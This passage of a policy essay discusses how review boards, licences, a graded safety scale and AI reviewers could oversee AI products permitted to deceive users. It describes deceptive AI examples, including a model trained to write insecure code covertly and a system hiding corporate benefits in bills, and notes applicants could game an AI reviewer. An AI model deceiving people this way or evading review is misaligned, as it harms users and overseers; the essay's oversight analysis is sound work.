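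Boards could review AI products if only builders who want permission to deceive had to apply. If the builders of one custom chatbot in 100 applied, full reviews would take about 81,000 hours of members' time, or two and a half hours for each existing member. But a builder can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in a minute, and the model's supplier may update it at any time. If each of the 30,000 chatbots changed once a month and every change needed approval, boards would have 360,000 more reviews a year, more than all the first reviews they do now. An approval would therefore have to remain valid through small changes by setting limits, such as which false beliefs the chatbot may create, in whom and for how long.

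Boards would need only about 112 full-time staff to review 200 classes of use, such as fraud drills or companions for people with dementia, even if they spent 100 times as long on each as on an ordinary full review. The extra time would let them test products and hear from the people affected. However, reviewing dementia companions as a class wouldn't show whether a particular company follows the family's written wishes. So boards could set conditions for each class, review individual products where the risk is high, and read only a sample of conversations.

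### Exempt and expedited uses

Some deception, such as the lies that characters tell in a detective game or the fake scam messages that a user requests, needs little review. A regulator could publish conditions for such uses, modeled on the Common Rule's exemption for harmless behavioral studies. A company that met them would register its product and start at once.

Registration would be quicker than the exemption for research, where someone other than the researcher usually takes 10 to 12 days to decide. But the company would be judging whether its own product was harmless, so inspectors would need to check some registrations at random and punish false ones. A single reviewer could handle doubtful cases, such as a game that children are likely to play.

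### Review boards for companies and for AI research

In 2013 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed "consumer subject review boards", small in-house committees that would review companies' plans to study or influence customers. Their members would come from different fields and follow published principles. Such a board can decide quickly, but it has the same conflict of interest as Facebook's internal panel.

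Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers who apply to certain grant programs to describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of professors from several disciplines discusses the statement with them, and they receive the funds only when the process is complete. In 2021 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an evaluation of the review's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant program. Every researcher who responded was willing to use it again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project.

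Those results suggest that researchers found the panel useful and tolerable, but not that it prevented harm. Only about 26 people responded, so the true share of researchers who changed their designs could be from 37% to 77%. A company that pays for its own products has no grant to lose, though a regulator, an app store or a hospital buying software could impose a similar condition.

### A graded scale for deceptive AI

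*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adapts the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It scores research on deceptive AI from 1 to 4 on five questions: how many ethical principles misuse could violate, how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The highest of the five scores sets the safety level, and each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

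| Level | Example | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program that bluffs at Liar's Poker | Ethics approval, consent where applicable, a record of how the deception works |
| 2 | Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy | Restricted access to the code, fewer technical details in publications |
| 3 | A model trained to write insecure code without saying so | Work on detecting and countering the deception, a named person responsible, automatic shutdown limits, outside review before publication |
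| 4 | A system that hides corporate benefits in amendments to real bills | Notice to the government, independent security audits, vetted staff, redacted publication |

The highest score sets the level, so low scores on other questions can't offset a serious danger. The insecure-code study scored 1 or 2 on four questions but 3 on the number of ethical principles at stake, so it belongs at level 3. The requirement to develop countermeasures at that level is also good, since whoever builds a deceptive system is well placed to learn how to detect it.

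The scale has weaknesses as a way of approving products. Its designers made it for research, and its question about how many people are involved would push any very popular product toward the top level, even a harmless game. It also requires reviewers to know in advance that a system will deceive. Cicero's designers had aimed for honesty, and Starace and colleagues concede that their scheme would not have flagged the project beforehand. When they scored borderline cases, they also considered how well the deception would work in real life, which is not one of the scale's five questions. Other reviewers might consider different factors, and the boards' record suggests that they would.

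### Licences and checks that loosen with experience

The state licenses doctors and lawyers, sets rules for them and punishes breaches, rather than having a committee approve each conversation with a patient or client. It could also license companies to run AI systems in particular roles, such as sending fraud drills to a bank's staff. The licence would specify whom the system may mislead, about what and until when, and would name the person responsible.

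Punishment afterwards works only if someone discovers the breach, as a public defender did when he recognised Mark Pautler's voice. Few people deceived by a chatbot would find out, so a licensing body would have to read logs itself rather than wait for complaints.

Utah has approved a cautious trial of AI prescribing. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments from a short list. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. A licensing body could supervise deceptive uses of AI in the same way, with a short list of false beliefs that the AI is allowed to create.

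The number of cases needed depends on how rare and how serious the harm is. If nothing goes wrong in 100 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 such cases it could be as high as about 0.6%. To rule out a harm that affects more than one user in 10,000, checkers would need about 30,000 cases without that harm. They would also need a way to learn what happened to users, because a conversation that reads well may still have led to a bad decision. Close checking should resume whenever the company changes the model substantially.

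### AI as a reviewer

AI could read far more applications and conversations than people can, but evidence of how accurately it judges ethics is limited. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to detect ethical concerns in medical research* (2024), Kannan Sridharan and Gowri Sivaramakrishnan gave four language models seven research cases. The models answered every question, but with a single prompt they did less well at spotting some risks and at judging whether a placebo was suitable. Repeated prompts improved the answers. When the models wrote consent forms, they sometimes left out possible risks.

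Today's models would probably do better, but seven cases are too few to give a useful error rate. It is also unclear what counts as a correct answer when human boards disagree. A model that sent Green's study to the full board would have agreed with 72% of the sites, but this would not show that the study needed a full review. GAO mentions a better test, in which boards review mock protocols to see whether they notice the main ethical problems. Researchers could give the same protocols to people and models.

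Applicants could also learn to satisfy an AI reviewer by testing drafts of their application on a similar model until a draft passed. They would find it harder to fool a reviewer that tested the product, by holding thousands of conversations with it and flagging any false statement the permission didn't cover. People could then read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest. The AI reviewer should not be a model made by the company under review.

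### The main objections

Approval can become a formality. The problems the FDA cited most often in formal warnings to review boards were poor minutes and missing written procedures, so a board that made bad decisions could still satisfy an inspector by keeping good records. Checks that loosen with experience are the best answer, because they depend on what the system did rather than on paperwork. The regulator should also send boards invented applications with serious flaws, as the US Government Accountability Office did in 2009.

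Applicants may choose a lenient board. Commercial boards reviewed 25% of the drug research in the FDA's data in 2012 and 48% in 2021, and two companies now do most of that work. Some experts told GAO that for-profit boards may approve studies quickly to please clients. University boards have a conflict of interest too, because their employers want the grants. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring researchers to tell a board about earlier reviews by other boards, but dropped the idea in 2006. A public licensing body deals with this problem better than Calo's internal boards, as long as companies can't choose the state with the easiest licence. If private boards do the work, the regulator should assign them and pay them from a common fund.

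Review could delay harmless uses. A game studio could reasonably object to waiting six weeks for permission to let a character lie, and the delay would hurt a small studio more than a large company with a legal department. Registering harmless uses as exempt removes the wait and lets boards spend their time on systems that mislead people who are ill, frightened or unable to refuse.

Some harms can be seen only across many people. Under the Common Rule, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, as risks of the research. Stanford's review covers harm to society, so it is the best of these designs for predicting such effects, but it can't measure them after a product launches. Measuring them requires a monitoring committee like the one in the CAST heart-drug trial, with access to results for a group of users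 who get a version without the deception.

Detecting rare harms requires large studies. Suppose a misleading chatbot raises the rate of some serious harm from one in 10,000 users to two in 10,000. A study would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A large chatbot company could fill both groups within a day, but it would then have to follow them up, for example through surveys or, with their consent, medical records.
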